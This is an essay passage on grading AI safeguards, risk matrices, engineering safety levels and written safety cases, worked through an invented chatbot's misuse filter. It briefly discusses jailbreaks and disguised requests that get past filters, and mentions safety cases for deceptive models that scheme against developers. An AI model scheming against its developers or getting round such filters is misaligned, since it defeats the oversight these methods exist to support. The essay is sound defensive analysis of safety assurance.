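In a risk register, a safeguard's grade is usually used to calculate the residual risk. The risk team first rates the inherent likelihood and impact, then grades the controls linked to the risk and lowers one or both ratings accordingly. Software can automate this calculation. iGrafx's *Test control effectiveness* describes a product in which linked controls reduce the inherent risk to the residual risk, and users adjust a control's rating when its effectiveness changes. According to iGrafx, many organizations formally review their controls once or twice a year.

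The weak point of ordered grades is the rule that converts a grade into a reduction in risk. Suppose the chatbot company's likelihood bands are 1–9, 10–99 and 100–999 successful misuses a year, and the rule lowers the risk by one band for a control graded partial and by two for one graded significant. With 100 attempts a year, the filter leaves 28 successes, so a one-band reduction is correct. With 900 attempts, the same filter leaves 252, so the risk stays in the same band and the rule overstates the reduction.

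With tenfold bands like these, only a safeguard that stops at least 90% of incidents can guarantee a fall of one band. A fall of two bands requires a cut of more than 90% even from the most favourable starting point, so an assessor who graded this filter "significant" would enter a lower residual risk than the filter could achieve. Narrower bands reduce this problem. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) takes the UK's National Risk Register as its model. Each likelihood band in the register is five times the one below, so a cut of 80% is enough to guarantee a fall of one band.

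A safeguard can lower the likelihood of a success while raising its average impact. With the earlier harm weights of 1, 2 and 10 units for the three routes, the filter raises the average harm per success from 2.2 units to about 4.8, because it removes mostly the mild cases. Lowering the likelihood in a register but leaving the impact unchanged will therefore understate the remaining risk.

The person who assigns the effectiveness grade often has a stake in it. Under the Australian Department of Finance's *Element 5*, the "control owner", who is responsible for implementing and maintaining a control, also assesses how effective it is, although someone else may review a critical control. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* warns that experts who know which ratings will bring a risk to senior managers' attention may, consciously or not, choose estimates that keep it below that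 level.

It is also unclear how to combine residual ratings, since nobody can say how many low risks equal a medium one. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) recommends that organizations combine their risk registers into an overall picture, partly because risks that are tolerable in each system may be too much in total. But according to an international standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, users of a risk matrix cannot aggregate risks in this way.

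### How a matrix can put the smaller risk first

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a rating in each cell. In the best-known criticism of these grids, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

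A small matrix is enough to show the last fault. Each cell below holds the likelihood score times the loss score.

| Likelihood | Loss under 1m (1) | Loss of 1–10m (2) | Loss of 10–100m (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 10–50% (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Under 10% (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If a risk's score is its likelihood grade multiplied by its loss grade, a 9% chance of losing 90m scores 1 × 3 = 3 and a 12% chance of losing 1.2m scores 2 × 2 = 4. A manager with money to fix only one would fix the second, even though the first has an expected loss of 8.1m, about 56 times the second's 0.144m.

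The first risk's cell covers expected losses from almost nothing to 10m, and the second's covers 0.1m to 5m. Because these ranges overlap, some pairs of risks will be ranked in the wrong order whichever cell ranks higher, even with better scores.

Scores from the same matrix are also a poor measure of how much a safeguard reduces risk. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a 90m loss from 12% to 9%. The score halves from 6 to 3, but the expected loss falls by only a quarter. Another safeguard lowers the chance of the same loss from 49% to 11%. This cuts the expected loss by 78%, but the score stays at 6. Rewarding teams for lowering scores would encourage them to look for risks just above a boundary.

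Reversals also occur with published matrices. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox and colleagues that uses a US military standard. One tank leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the severity of the one-ounce leak is rated negligible and that of the ten-pound leak marginal or worse. The first leak is therefore rated a medium risk and the second a high risk, even though the first tank loses 52.5 pounds a week and the second loses ten.

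Cox's harshest finding is that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when more severe hazards are rarer. Suppose a matrix scores frequency and severity from 0 to 1, with each axis divided into two bands at 0.5. It rates a hazard low if both values are in the lower band and medium if only one is. Suppose also that frequency and severity always add up to 0.8, and that risk is their product. A hazard with 0.4 on each axis rates low and has a risk of 0.16, while a hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.1 rates medium and has a risk of 0.07. Under this assumption, every medium hazard has a smaller risk than every low one, so using the ratings to pick the larger risk from such a pair always gives the wrong answer.

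This pattern is ordinary, since people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. Vatanpour and colleagues therefore looked for it in real data on twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix rated some infections "low" even though their calculated risks differed a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3, but it did not put any of the real infections in the wrong order. Reversals appeared only when the researchers generated extra points from a curve fitted to the data. This was an easy test, because blood services had already dealt with the serious risks and the data included little above "low" that the matrix could misplace. The researchers had also assigned the severity values by judgement.

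### The defence, and when a matrix ranks correctly

Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept the mathematical criticisms but dispute their importance. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, values a matrix for keeping a workshop on track and provoking discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. Talbot also objects that critics study poorly defined matrices without the inputs people use with them. The Ministry of Defence recommends using a matrix as a coarse early sift to show analysts where to spend their time, but advises against using it to judge absolute risk, total risk or compliance with a numerical target. Vatanpour and colleagues oppose abandoning matrices, but want the results to inform decisions without determining them.

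This is a reasonable defence of using a matrix in a workshop. It offers little to someone deciding whether a chatbot's remaining risk is low enough for release, because that decision depends on absolute risk. Ratings also take time. Wolters Kluwer, the information company, advises people debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 to map out possible accidents and check the critical controls instead.

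Cox did work out when a matrix can be trusted, at least for its extreme ratings. The blog post Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three conditions:

- Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green one.
- A risk that grows steadily in both likelihood and impact must pass through an intermediate colour on its way from green to red.
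- Risks of equal size should have the same colour. A grid of rectangles can't achieve this everywhere, because lines of equal risk are curves, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions. The bottom row and left column are green, the top right cell is red, and the remaining three cells are yellow. If both axes run from 0 to 1 in equal bands, the largest green risk is 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 and the smallest red risk is 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. Every red risk is therefore larger than every green one, but yellow risks overlap with both.

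Even with these colours, a matrix can rank risks wrongly if its bands are badly chosen. On the matrix above, a 9% chance of losing 90m would be green despite its expected loss of 8.1m, while red would begin at an expected loss of only 5m (50% × 10m). Ending the loss scale at 50m would correct the ordering, but the matrix could then not include a 90m loss. Many users also get the colours wrong. According to JPT, a petroleum-engineering magazine, most of the papers in one review had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

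*Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) showed that logarithmic scales, whose bands grow by a constant factor, separate hazards more clearly when their sizes vary widely. The International Maritime Organization's matrix for ship safety uses such scales, and its users add the two scores because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The matrix is part of Formal Safety Assessment, a method that shipping regulators adopted in 2002 and have revised several times. IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) still calls the method a rational and useful tool for making rules.

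With tenfold bands on both axes, a single cell covers a hundredfold range of risk, as the Ministry of Defence points out. If the totals for two risks differ by two points or more, the risk with the higher total is always larger. If they differ by one point, the risk with the lower total may actually be up to ten times larger. Risks with the same total may differ by a factor of up to a hundred. The two risks from the worked example would tie on such a scale, because the 9% risk falls in the band from 1% to 10% and the 12% risk in the band from 10% to 100%. A tie describes a 56-fold difference poorly, but it would not direct the manager to the wrong risk.

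### Grades tied to measured quantities

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems and similar equipment also use ordered grades, but theirs correspond to measured or calculated quantities. The main standard is IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic systems. Ladkin (2008) reports that Britain's safety regulator uses it to judge whether a system has reduced risk to as low as reasonably practicable, as English law requires.

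One of its grades concerns diagnostic coverage, the share of a component's dangerous failures that automatic self-tests detect. If a valve controller has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours and its self-tests catch 92 of them, its diagnostic coverage is 92%. The standard sorts the results into classes:

| Diagnostic coverage | Dangerous failures detected | Left undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% to under 90% | Over 10%, up to 40% |
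| Medium | 90% to under 99% | Over 1%, up to 10% |
| High | 99% or more | 1% or less |

On this scale the chatbot's filter, at 72%, would be "low" rather than "significant".

The other grade is the safety integrity level, or SIL, which sets how reliably a whole safety function must work. For a function that has to act at most once a year, the standard limits the average probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, it limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

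| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

These grades can be used in a calculation, unlike "partial". Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and a SIL 2 function is meant to open a valve when it does. The tank will burst between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years. The plant's manager can compare that range with a limit on how often the tank may burst.

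The standard also has a cap, similar to the one in MITRE's rubric. Schneider Electric's *Hardware Fault Tolerance (HFT) and Safe Failure Fraction (SFF)* explains that the highest level a system can reach depends partly on how many faults it can survive and what share of its failures are safe. A complex device with no backup, in which between 60% and 90% of failures are either harmless or caught by self-tests, can reach only SIL 1, however low its calculated failure rate. The cap protects against optimistic calculations, which are a concern with AI safeguards too.

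Grades with numerical boundaries still require judgement. Krisper describes the related scheme for cars, in which engineers rank how often a driver is exposed to a hazardous situation. One rank covers situations that occur a few times a year and the next covers those that occur once a month or more, so one that occurs eight times a year has no clear rank. Manufacturers have a strong reason to argue for the lower rank in such cases, because it can lower the resulting safety level by one, which Krisper estimates may halve the development effort.

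### What an AI safeguard would need

A company could already label its filter "low coverage, 60–90%". For the label to mean what it does on a valve controller, the company would first have to define a dangerous failure, which for the chatbot might be a usable answer to a request on a list of prohibited subjects. It would also have to choose what to count, because the filter misses 5% of direct requests, which would fall within the SIL 1 band for occasional use, and 50% of disguised ones, which would be too high for any level. Since people attack the chatbot 100 times a year, the hourly limits are the fairer comparison. SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, but the filter lets through 28 attempts a year.

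Showing that a filter deserves a better grade takes more testing. If the filter blocks every attempt, testers need 29 attempts to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10%. They need 299 to show that it misses fewer than 1%, and 2,995 for fewer than 0.1%. If even one attempt gets through, they need more. An AI company can run this many tests, particularly if software generates the attempts.

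The harder problem is that the calculation treats test attempts as a random sample of future attacks. Unlike worn valves, attackers often look for weaknesses that the tests missed, and they retry. A filter that stops 99% of attempts would be in the "high" class, yet someone who made 69 independent attempts would have an even chance of getting through at least once. Attempts are rarely independent, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it and publish it.

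A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, resembles a design fault more than a worn part. In IEC 61508, calculated failure rates cover random hardware failures. For design faults, including those in software, the standard instead prescribes development and checking methods that become stricter at higher safety integrity levels. A company that borrowed only the table of numbers would leave out the part of the standard that better fits its problem.

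A grade for an AI safeguard would therefore have to describe the attacker as well as the share of attacks stopped. The company might write: "medium: fewer than 10% of disguised requests succeeded when five outside specialists had 40 hours each and could see the filter's responses." All five specialists could still have got through at least once, so the company should also report how many did. The other routes would need separate grades, or a statement that the filter does not cover them.

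The grade would also need an expiry condition. A new model, a change to the filter or a newly published jailbreak could invalidate it at any time, so an annual review would be too slow. NIST recommends indicators with thresholds fixed in advance, so that the organisation re-examines its controls when a reading falls outside the limits. For the chatbot, the indicator could be the number of successful misuses that reviewers find in a monthly sample of conversations. The count would exclude any misuse the reviewers failed to recognise, but a sharp rise would justify withdrawing the grade and testing again.

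This takes far more work than choosing between three words, and for many minor risks the effort would be wasted. It makes most sense for rare and very severe harms, where a vague grade is least informative. The safety consultancy Primatech notes that on a typical matrix, the cell for the highest severity and lowest likelihood covers the largest range of risk, so the events that matter most get the most uncertain ratings. An AI developer's rating of "very low" for a catastrophic misuse falls in that cell.

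## The case for written arguments in safety cases

A grade that comes with a description of the attacker, a list of uncovered routes and an expiry condition already contains much of a written argument. Supporters of safety cases want the assessor to write the full argument. Whether a filter that stops 72% of attempts is good enough depends on who the attackers are, how hard the testers tried, which other safeguards the filter relies on and how much harm the company will accept. If a manager receives the assessor's reasoning on these points as well as the 72% figure, they can look for the weakest reason and ask about it instead of taking it all on trust.

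Safety cases grew out of industrial disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) names the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor, the 1974 explosion at a factory in Flixborough and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Companies in such industries had traditionally shown that a design was safe by following set rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), critics objected that the rules did not push companies to assess safety comprehensively. With a safety case, reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise.

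### What "supported by" asserts

The most common way to draw such an argument is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six basic elements:

- A goal is a claim, such as "System X can tolerate single component failures".
- A strategy explains how a goal follows from the goals beneath it.
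- A solution is a reference to a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
- A context defines a term or limits the scope of a claim.
- An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.
- A justification gives the author's reason for choosing a particular goal or strategy.

One kind of arrow, "in context of", attaches contexts, assumptions and justifications. The other, "supported by", runs from a goal down to its sub-goals or evidence.

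Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes a simpler notation with three elements. A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, evidence is again a reference to a document, and an argument node describes how the evidence leads to the claim. Authors may leave out the argument node if the link is straightforward or their readers will already understand it.

"Supported by" in GSN is a much stronger claim than "supports" in a control mapping. NIST's label covers even partial help, so the chatbot's filter supports the goal of preventing misuse although it does nothing about stolen accounts. In GSN, the arrows below a goal mean that the sub-goals together are enough to establish it. Putting only the filter's test report beneath "The company prevents misuse" would therefore make a false claim. A GSN argument is bad if its sub-goals fall well short of the goal,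 even though a mapping with the same gap can be correct in every row.

The arrow is still only an assertion. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group stresses that using the notation does not show that what it documents is true, and a careless author can draw an arrow between any two boxes.

### The chatbot's filter as an argument

Suppose the directors of the invented chatbot company will accept an average of at most 30 successful misuses a year. The argument for release might run as follows.

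| Element | Text |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The risk of misuse is acceptable |
| Context | "Acceptable" means an average of no more than 30 successful attempts a year |
| Assumption A | People will keep making 60 direct requests, 30 disguised requests and 10 attempts through stolen accounts each year |
| Assumption B | There are no other routes to misuse |
| Strategy | Argue over each route |
| Goal 1 | About 3 direct requests succeed each year |
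| Assumption C, for goal 1 | A separate rule suspends an account after one blocked request |
| Goal 2 | About 15 disguised requests succeed each year |
| Goal 3 | About 10 attempts through stolen accounts succeed each year |
| Evidence | Tests of the filter for goals 1 and 2, and a log of account thefts for goal 3 |

The three lower goals account for all 28 attempts that get through, so a reader can add them up and compare the total with 30. All 28 have to be included because the arrows mean that the lower goals together are enough to establish the top goal. Without goal 3, the argument would account for only 18 successful attempts and would support no conclusion about the total. Changing the top goal to "The filter prevents misuse" would not hide the 28 either, because each of them would be a counterexample. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns against a similar oversimplification,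 a top goal of "all hazards have been mitigated" when the company has dealt only with the major ones.

The filter contributes nothing to goal 3, which is true only because thieves make just ten attempts (assumption A). If word spreads that stolen accounts work, as in the earlier example with 61 successes, the top goal is false. Without the suspension rule (assumption C), more direct requests would succeed and the total would rise to about 39. A label or grade for the filter would not have shown either dependence. Colleagues who want to relax the suspension rule because it annoys customers can see from the argument that doing so would also let more direct requests succeed.

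The limit of 30 also needs a reason. Under the harm weights used earlier, stolen accounts cause most of the remaining harm, so a limit on the number of attempts may be the wrong one. A reviewer could ask the directors to justify it, and GSN has an element for recording their answer.

Suppose the directors had set the limit at 20. When evidence falls short, the Working Group advises weakening the lowest claim until the evidence supports it, then working back up to revise every claim that depends on it. In this example the lower goals are already as strong as the evidence allows, so the top goal would be unsupported. The company would have to raise its limit openly, add a safeguard or hold back the release. It would not have to make that choice if it used a risk register that labelled the filter "partial".

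### Marking what is missing

Authors often have to show an argument before they have finished it, and GSN lets them mark the gaps. A hollow diamond under a goal means that nobody has developed the support for it. If the limit were 20, the company might plan a login check that would cut the successes through stolen accounts from ten to two, bringing the total down to 20. Goal 3 gets a diamond until there is evidence for the check, so the manager can see that the release depends on a safeguard that doesn't exist yet.

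Evidence may also exist but be too weak for the claim. Safety engineers call such a gap in the grounds for confidence an assurance deficit. In GSN, a small black square on an arrow or element points to a separate argument for trusting it. One of the Working Group's examples concerns the design document for an insulin pump, whose author might have used a faulty word processor. The argument about this deficit has to address whether there is any sign of such a fault and how much one would weaken the rest of the safety case. The deficit is acceptable because nobody has reported such a fault and tests on the finished pump would expose a mistake in the document.

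The filter has a more serious deficit. If the company tested it on only 20 disguised requests, the upper end of the forecast is 34 successes a year, which is over the directors' limit of 30. Testing it on 2,000 requests would lower the upper end to about 29 and would cost little.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. In GSN, it appears as a challenge with a dashed arrow to whatever it attacks, and a cross marks any element it defeats. Hawkins distinguishes rebuttals, which are reasons to think the claim is false, from undercutting challenges, which break the link between the claim and its evidence but leave open whether the claim is true. The Working Group acknowledges that its standard does not use these terms consistently. Company records showing 25 successful disguised requests last year would rebut goal 2. If the testers' disguises were clumsier than those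 of real attackers, that would undercut goal 2, because the filter may or may not stop half of the real attackers' requests.

A challenge to a safety argument can be challenged in turn. In one of Hawkins's examples, someone finds a threat missing from a register that should list every threat, and the argument's author answers that the threat is unrealistic where the system will operate. The finished diagram can keep both the challenge and the answer, so later reviewers need not repeat the dispute and can reopen it if the system moves somewhere else.

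Experts have to judge how far a defeat spreads up the diagram. The Working Group describes a goal that rests on three sub-goals, perhaps about the product, the process that made it and its record in use. If the third is defeated, the goal may survive with weaker support. The chatbot's argument would look the same as a diagram, but each of its three goals covers a different share of the attempts, so if any one fails, the total no longer has a basis. Because the arrows are identical, a reader has to work out this difference from the text.

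None of these marks helps with a route to misuse that nobody has thought of. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists untreated hazards and personal bias among the possible defeaters of a safety case. Both apply to almost any safety case, so a reviewer should probably raise them every time.

### Logic before weight

Assurance 2.0 is a stricter method, built on the claims-arguments-evidence approach. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), treats a written argument as an approximation to a deductively valid proof, one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, set out three stages of assessment:

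1. Reviewers check whether each claim follows from the claims beneath it, and whether the evidence fits the claims it supports.
2. They look for defeaters.
3. Only then, if it is useful, do they assign numbers to their confidence.

The order matters because confidence in the parts gives little reason for confidence in the whole if the whole does not follow from them. If the chatbot's author forgot about stolen accounts, reviewers could be 99% sure of goals 1 and 2 and still have no grounds for the top goal. For less dangerous systems, Bloomfield and Rushby would relax their demands for evidence and rigour to save money, but they would still require the argument to be logically sound.

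The method also splits the use of evidence into two steps. The filter's test report supports a "measured" claim, that the filter stopped 1,000 of 2,000 disguised requests. The argument needs a "useful" claim, that the filter will stop about half of the disguised requests from real attackers. To connect the two, the author adds a side-claim stating the conditions under which the second follows from the first, for example that the testers' disguises were as good as the attackers'. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt. Here, a security specialist might well dispute the side-claim, though hardly anyone would dispute the count of 1,000.

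No one can prove that a chatbot is safe. Hawkins describes safety arguments as mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes a claim probable but not certain. Assurance 2.0 accepts that uncertainty remains, but requires authors to state it in claims and listed doubts instead of leaving it implicit in an arrow. Its harder requirement is that soundness be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment. A jailbreak published next month could change the assessment of an AI safeguard, so a company could meet this requirement only with a narrow claim, perhaps one limited to attacks known on a given date and backed by monitoring for new ones.

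*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. In its scheme, an exploratory defeater that survives investigation makes the claim "unsupported", while an exact defeater, which negates the claim, makes it "false". If goal 2 is unsupported because the testers were clumsy, the company needs better tests, but if it is false because 25 disguised requests succeeded last year, the company needs a better filter or a weaker claim. The paper also adds a category to the method's list of remaining doubts, covering the conditions in which people will use the system. It suggests monitoring the safety case in operation as one way to manage these doubts.

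Every defeater must eventually be resolved or become a residual doubt that someone has shown to be harmless enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts into four classes. A significant doubt poses a risk above the threshold of concern, so the author must address it. A minor doubt is below the threshold on its own, but many together might exceed it. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks software might be fine, but a hundred might not. A group of minor doubts is manageable if their combined risk stays below the threshold. Negligible doubts are trivial however many there are.

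These classes are ordered grades, and assessors usually assign them by judgement, so the method still has the problems of grading, but only for the doubts left after the argument has dealt with everything else. The method also keeps the chatbot's author from claiming that the filter prevents misuse and then listing the 28 successes as an accepted doubt. Those successes are residual risk and belong in the claims, while the doubts are about whether 28 is the right number.

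### The move to frontier AI

Safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, became a field of research in 2024. Clymer and three co-authors published an influential framework early that year, and the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases one of its research agendas. In October, Buhl and colleagues sketched what one might contain:

- The scope was a model open to anyone with a free online account, with an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff.
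- The objective was to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million a year.
- The argument was that the model could not do catastrophic harm even if it tried, because it fell short of certain red lines for dangerous capabilities.
- The evidence included capability tests, reports from outside testers and experts' advice on where to put the red lines.

The safety case in the sketch would also expire. It would allow for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and software, and for a limited amount of further training, after which the developer would need a new one. Buhl and colleagues did not claim that such an argument would be sufficient even for the models of the time. Once a model crosses the red lines, the developer can no longer argue that it is incapable, and has to argue instead that its safeguards work or that the model will not use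 its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. Both are harder to show.

Other researchers soon wrote safety case templates and sketches for particular dangers, including cyberattacks, misuse, and models that scheme against their developers. *Safety Cases*, written for the AI Security Institute by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, and lists open questions about method. Anthropic and Google DeepMind made safety cases part of their safety policies.

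This work drew its authority from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with long-established safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) object that it used the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. All three work at the University of York, where GSN originated. They argue that the record of those industries is a reason to use safety cases for AI only if AI developers adopt the methods that made them useful there.

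Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of the AI proposals. An engineer's safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, whereas the AI versions are mostly arguments, made once a model exists, that it is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. They give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because test flights do not end in crashes. A full case for an AI model would cover, for example, what the developer removed from the training data and why it chose a particular design. They suspect that the narrower version has already misled readers, including researchers who took safety cases to mean that testing can stop once a company has one convincing argument.

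The point about timing seems right, and it applies to the chatbot. An argument that begins with the finished filter leaves out why the company switched it off for vetted customers, and that decision led to most of the remaining harm. AI researchers could reply that they focused on deployment because that was the decision developers faced. Clymer and colleagues did say that their framework could also apply to training decisions, and Buhl and colleagues noted that some industries start the safety case before development.

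Another criticism concerns a template about cyberattacks in which evidence directly supports the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument in between. Feakins and colleagues say that this misses a core aspect of the notation. That is a little too strong, because Adelard, which developed the notation, allows authors to skip the argument node when the link is straightforward. But this link isn't straightforward, because concluding "no risk" from test results requires an argument that the tests covered every relevant kind of attack and that the results reflect the model's full capabilities.

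The York paper's own example has a related weakness. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and it supports this by examining two dangers, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. Feakins and colleagues describe these as two of many possible dangers, but the arrows in GSN mean that dealing with these two is sufficient to meet the top goal. Adding an undeveloped goal for the other dangers would have fixed this.

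### When the argument becomes paperwork

The most damaging evidence against written arguments is the safety case for a Nimrod aircraft that the Royal Air Force lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise". It was a long document full of reasons, and it gave people confidence that it did not deserve. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care.

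Hawkins connects the finding with three criticisms by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Authors who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. They often start after the design is complete, when it is too late to change much. They may also treat the document as the goal. All three problems could affect an AI company writing a safety case a week before a product launch. The author could write four well-evidenced pages about direct requests, which the filter handles well, and address stolen accounts only through the claim that "no other routes exist".

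Hawkins replies that authors should attack their own argument while they are building it. After drawing each level of goals, they list serious challenges to it. They then answer each challenge in one of five ways: rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, adding a separate argument for confidence, adding one about how people will operate the system, or arranging to monitor for the problem. In a worked example about an insulin pump, the author starts with three hazards from the company's log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The author then searches for challenges and finds a report of allergic reactions to the pump's materials. The log does not mention this hazard, so the author has to add it as a fourth.

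He would also separate the argument about risk from the arguments about confidence. The risk argument would include only statements with a direct role in how the harm comes about or how a safeguard stops it. Staff qualifications and the quality of testing tools would go in separate arguments, linked where they matter. This should make padding easier to spot. In the chatbot's case, a page on the testers' credentials could no longer appear among the claims about routes and make the coverage look more complete.

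These habits are sensible, but the pump example is invented, and the person searching for challenges is the author, who has the most to lose from finding any, though Hawkins adds an independent review. It is hard to say how much these habits help, because there is little evidence about whether safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective but that empirical studies are scarce, partly because the relevant accidents are rare. According to a figure Feakins and colleagues cite, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN by 2014, which shows that the notation is popular but not that the aircraft are safer.

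### What a yes-or-no claim leaves out

A claim in a safety case is either true or false, so a top claim of "safe enough" does not show a manager how much risk is left. A chatbot with 5 successful misuses a year and one with 28 would both meet a limit of 30. Their safety cases could have the same top claim, and a manager who read only that claim could not choose between them. It would also be impossible to add up the risk from ten products that all count as safe enough. This is one reason some critics would prefer AI companies to publish risk reports instead.

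The usual reply is to state the amount in the claim. Buhl and colleagues did this with a limit of 1 in 10 million, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that some nuclear safety cases include a probability of failure in the top claim. They keep that probability separate from the reviewers' confidence that the claim is true. For the chatbot, the author could replace "The risk of misuse is acceptable" with one claim that about 28 attempts succeed each year and another that the company can accept 28. The manager could then agree with the estimate and still reject the risk.

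Another reply comes from the British requirement to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, which lets companies stop only when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Under this rule, the author would have to show that the limit of 30 is met and also explain why the company should tolerate the ten successes through stolen accounts when a second login step might prevent most of them. The top claim is still yes-or-no, but supporting it requires discussing the remaining risk and who has agreed to bear it.

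A number in the top claim also needs support, which is hard to find for the worst harms. To show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that an event has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of happening each year, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without the event. The case for a frontier model therefore has to rest on reasons why the event could not happen, such as the model's lack of skill or the strength of its safeguards. A reader can examine those reasons one by one, but they rarely show whether the chance is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10,000.

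## The case for probabilities

A manager can agree with every step of a written argument and still not know whether a second safeguard is worth buying. Supporters of probabilities think such decisions need a number, even a rough one.

An estimate that the chatbot's filter misses 28% of attempts lets the manager predict 28 successes from 100 attempts a year and compare that number with the directors' limit of 30. If a successful misuse costs the company $10,000 on average, the 28 cost $280,000 a year, so a measure that halved them would be worth up to $140,000 a year. The manager can also check the estimate later. If reviewers find 45 successes among next year's 100 attempts, either the estimate was wrong or the attackers have changed, and the company has to find out which. The manager couldn't check the grade "partial" in this way. For rare harms, even a number may take millions of years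 to check, as with the limit of 1 in 10 million a year.

AI developers mostly manage the most serious risks without probability estimates. They test a model for a dangerous capability and add a prescribed set of safeguards if it crosses a threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) objects that this procedure does not measure the risk itself, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. Published numbers would also help experts find exactly where they disagree, which is hard when they have all written "high".

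### The chance of harm and the chance of being wrong

Reviewers can also state their confidence in an argument as a probability, which people easily confuse with the probability of harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and such predictions have been wrong one time in 20, listeners can be 95% confident in this one. The 95% describes the forecaster's record and would still make sense if the forecast were itself a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun.

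Bloomfield and Rushby connect the chance of harm with uncertainty in the world, such as how many sensors will fail on a flight. They connect confidence with uncertainty about the world, such as whether a test shows what its designers think it shows. A developer can often make reviewers more confident in a claim by stating a higher chance of harm. For example, reviewers will be surer that the chatbot has no more than 40 successful misuses a year than that it has no more than 28.

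The two can be joined in one formula, which Bloomfield and Rushby take from guidance on nuclear plants:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + (1 − confidence) × risk if it is wrong

Suppose reviewers are 90% sure that the chatbot's argument is right. If it is wrong, the likely reason is that word has spread about stolen accounts, which would mean 61 successes. The overall forecast is then 0.9 × 28 + 0.1 × 61 = 31.3 successes, which is over the directors' limit even though the argument's own figure of 28 is under it.

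Doubt about a safety argument can matter far more than the probability it supports when the risk is a catastrophe. Suppose a developer argues that its model has a 1 in 10 million chance a year of causing one. Reviewers are 99% sure that the argument is right, and they think the chance would be 1 in 1,000 if it were wrong. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the developer's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt, so a lower figure from the developer would barely help. The reviewers would have to be 99.99% sure to bring the total down to about 1 in 5 million. They would also have to defend the 1 in 1,000 estimate, which is awkward because the developer's argument does not cover the case where it is wrong.

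### Adding a second safeguard

Suppose the company considers a second safeguard, a program that reads the chatbot's answers and blocks harmful ones. Tested on its own, it misses 30% of attempts. If the two safeguards fail independently, both miss 0.28 × 0.30 = 8.4% of attempts, and the yearly total falls from 28 to about 8.

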